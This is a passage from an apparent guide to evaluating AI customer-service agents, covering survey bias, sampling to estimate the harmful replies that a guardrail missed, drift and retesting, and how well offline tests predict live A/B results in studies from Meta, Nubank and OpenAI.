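The Copilot team surveyed about 200 of its most active users during a test. Of the 25 who answered, three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. Nobody reported a decline, but the survey alone can't rule out that a substantial share of users noticed one, because about 175 didn't answer. If all of them had thought the suggestions were worse, that share would be about 88%, though this is very unlikely.

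The shop would learn more by asking 200 randomly chosen customers for a rating and following up with those who don't answer, perhaps with a small voucher, than by collecting thousands of voluntary ratings. Complaints also come from a self-selected group, but they are useful for finding serious failures that the shop can then look for in other conversations.

### Estimating the harm that a filter missed

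Reading a random sample of sent replies is a slow way to find the harmful ones that a guardrail missed. If about one reply in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

The shop can read more of the replies that are most likely to be harmful, such as those that scored just below the guardrail's threshold:

| Sent replies | Number | Number read | Harmful ones found | Estimated total harmful |
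| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 80 |
| All others | 959,120 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each group's estimate is its size multiplied by the share of harmful replies in its sample. The groups need separate calculations because pooling the samples would give eight harmful replies in 4,000, which implies almost 2,000 among all sent replies instead of 80.

The zero in the second row is weak evidence that the group contains no harmful replies. After 2,000 clean replies, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 0.15%, or 1,400 replies in this group. If the guardrail correctly blocked 900 harmful replies, its estimated recall is 92%, but its true recall could be below 40%. Showing that the group contains fewer than 100 harmful replies would require reviewing almost 29,000 replies and finding them all clean.

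A model judge could read every sent reply, and the shop could correct its results with a random sample graded by experts, using the method Ali and colleagues recommend for test scores. But when harm is this rare, the sample will contain few or no harmful replies, so it shows little about what the judge misses. Ordinary code can check for some harms more cheaply, for instance by comparing every address in a reply with the customer's own record.

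### Drift and when to test again

Drift is a change in an agent's results over time. It can come from changes to the agent's configuration, such as a model update or a supplier's change to a tool, or from changes in what customers ask.

A shift in the mix of requests can lower an agent's success rate even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose a shop's agent handles 90% of delivery questions and 60% of refund requests correctly. If refunds rise from 20% of traffic to 50%, the overall success rate falls from 84% to 75%. The shop should therefore report results separately for each type of request.

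A fixed test set, such as the same 100 cases run every night, helps separate the two causes. If the score falls by more than the usual variation between runs, the configuration has probably changed, even if nobody at the shop changed it. If the score holds steady while live results get worse, the requests have probably changed, and the test set needs new cases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends running the same automatic checks in tests and in production, and investigating when the results diverge.

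A company that checks one measure every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

Upgrading to a more capable model can also break a working agent. When Nubank moved its card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up the customer's data before answering, because the instructions had never explicitly told it to. One added instruction fixed this. The GPT-5 version then did better with customers and in tests, although its test answers were too long. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agent.

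Ali and colleagues call for a new evaluation after any change to the configuration. Pan, Hong and Xie would document each change and retest the parts it affects. The second approach is cheaper but requires the team to predict what a change will affect, which is difficult with a language model. At 8.8 cents per refund, a run of 100 test cases costs the shop about $9, so it may as well run the whole set every time and save the more expensive tests for larger changes:

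| Change | Tests beyond the standard set |
| --- | --- |
| A few words in the instructions | None, unless the score changes |
| New model | Repeated runs, a new sample graded by people, then an A/B test |
| New tool or higher refund limit | Attempts to make the agent break the rules, and a check of the guardrail |
| New kind of request | Expert review of live cases, some of which join the test set |

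Pan, Hong and Xie also warn that a company can't calculate incident rates unless it records how much the agent was used. Ten wrong refunds in December is a lower rate than five in November if December had three times as many requests.

### Whether test scores predict live results

A test is a good basis for choosing between versions of an agent only if the versions that score better also do better with customers. Few studies check this. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviews 84 papers on evaluating agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, 30% economic ones and 30% human-centred ones such as trust. Only 5% measured anything over time. Companies may measure more than they publish, so the review is weak evidence of what they do privately.

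Much of the evidence compares one test with another. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) introduces KAMI, a set of routine office tasks such as finding figures in spreadsheets and databases. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the benchmark, ran it on 35 model configurations. Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B beat the older Qwen2.5 72B on a public test of tool use, 65.9 to 63.4, but lost on KAMI, 37.8% to 71.1%.

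Eighteen of the configurations also had scores on the telecom part of τ²-bench. Calculated from Roig's tables, the rank correlation between their KAMI and τ²-bench scores is about 0.06, where 1 means both tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. With a sample of 18, the true correlation could still be moderate, and the models are now old. KAMI is also a benchmark, so the result shows that two tests can disagree but not which one better predicts success in a company.

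Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging tests by predictive validity, which is how well a test's rankings match rankings on tasks outside it. They cite a competition for industrial agents in which teams saw their scores on public tasks before a hidden evaluation. The rank correlation between public and hidden results was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning and −0.13 for 13 teams on execution. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues acknowledge having no data that link rankings to results in deployment.

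Across 11 versions of Nubank's card agent, those that failed fewer of the bank's tests got better customer ratings. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised tNPS by 37 points, while one that barely improved in tests had almost no gain in tNPS. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong. But the versions differed a lot because later ones had new tools, so the result is weaker evidence that the tests can detect small improvements.

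The best evidence comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from offline tests with the results of 27 A/B tests of a chat assistant. A classifier scored each version's answers in 4,832 fixed conversations by how likely the user was to return within six hours. The researchers then used past A/B tests to fit a formula that predicted the change in engagement from differences in this score, together with three other measures.

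They froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. Engagement changed significantly in 68 of these:

| | Raw score | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes predicted | 72 | 75 |
| Correct predictions | 24 | 58 |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. The raw score ranked the two models in the wrong order in 31 of these 35 comparisons, and the formula corrected for this because it included the tier. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the formula's F1 was 66.7% and the raw score's was 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A team that only wants to compare two sets of instructions for the same model may gain little from such a formula.

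On a separate set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated score reached an F1 of 72.4%, while five other evaluation methods already in use at Meta ranged from 0% to 46.7%. A test that a company's teams rely on may therefore not predict live results.

Engagement would be a poor target for the refund agent, since a customer who returns within six hours probably still has a problem. But the shop could copy the method by recording each version's test score before release and comparing it with the A/B test's change in solved requests.

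Simulated customers may be one reason tests fail to predict live results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that users played by a language model ask more questions and are more polite than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that automatic grading can differ from how people judge the conversation, even on whether the agent completed the task.

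Replaying real conversations avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last response from recent conversations and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and recorded the predictions before release. Across several models, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

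*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 study, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least that factor, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The 92% is imprecise because the comparison included at most 20 behaviours. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

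The shop could test a new version of its agent by replaying last month's requests, but not with live tools, because each replay might pay the refund again. OpenAI faced the same problem with coding agents and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original files and a database of past tool calls, a classifier could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones. For refunds, using a copy of the payments database would be simpler than imitating the tools. The replay would still test only one response at a time, so it wouldn't show whether a customer would have given up after reading that response.
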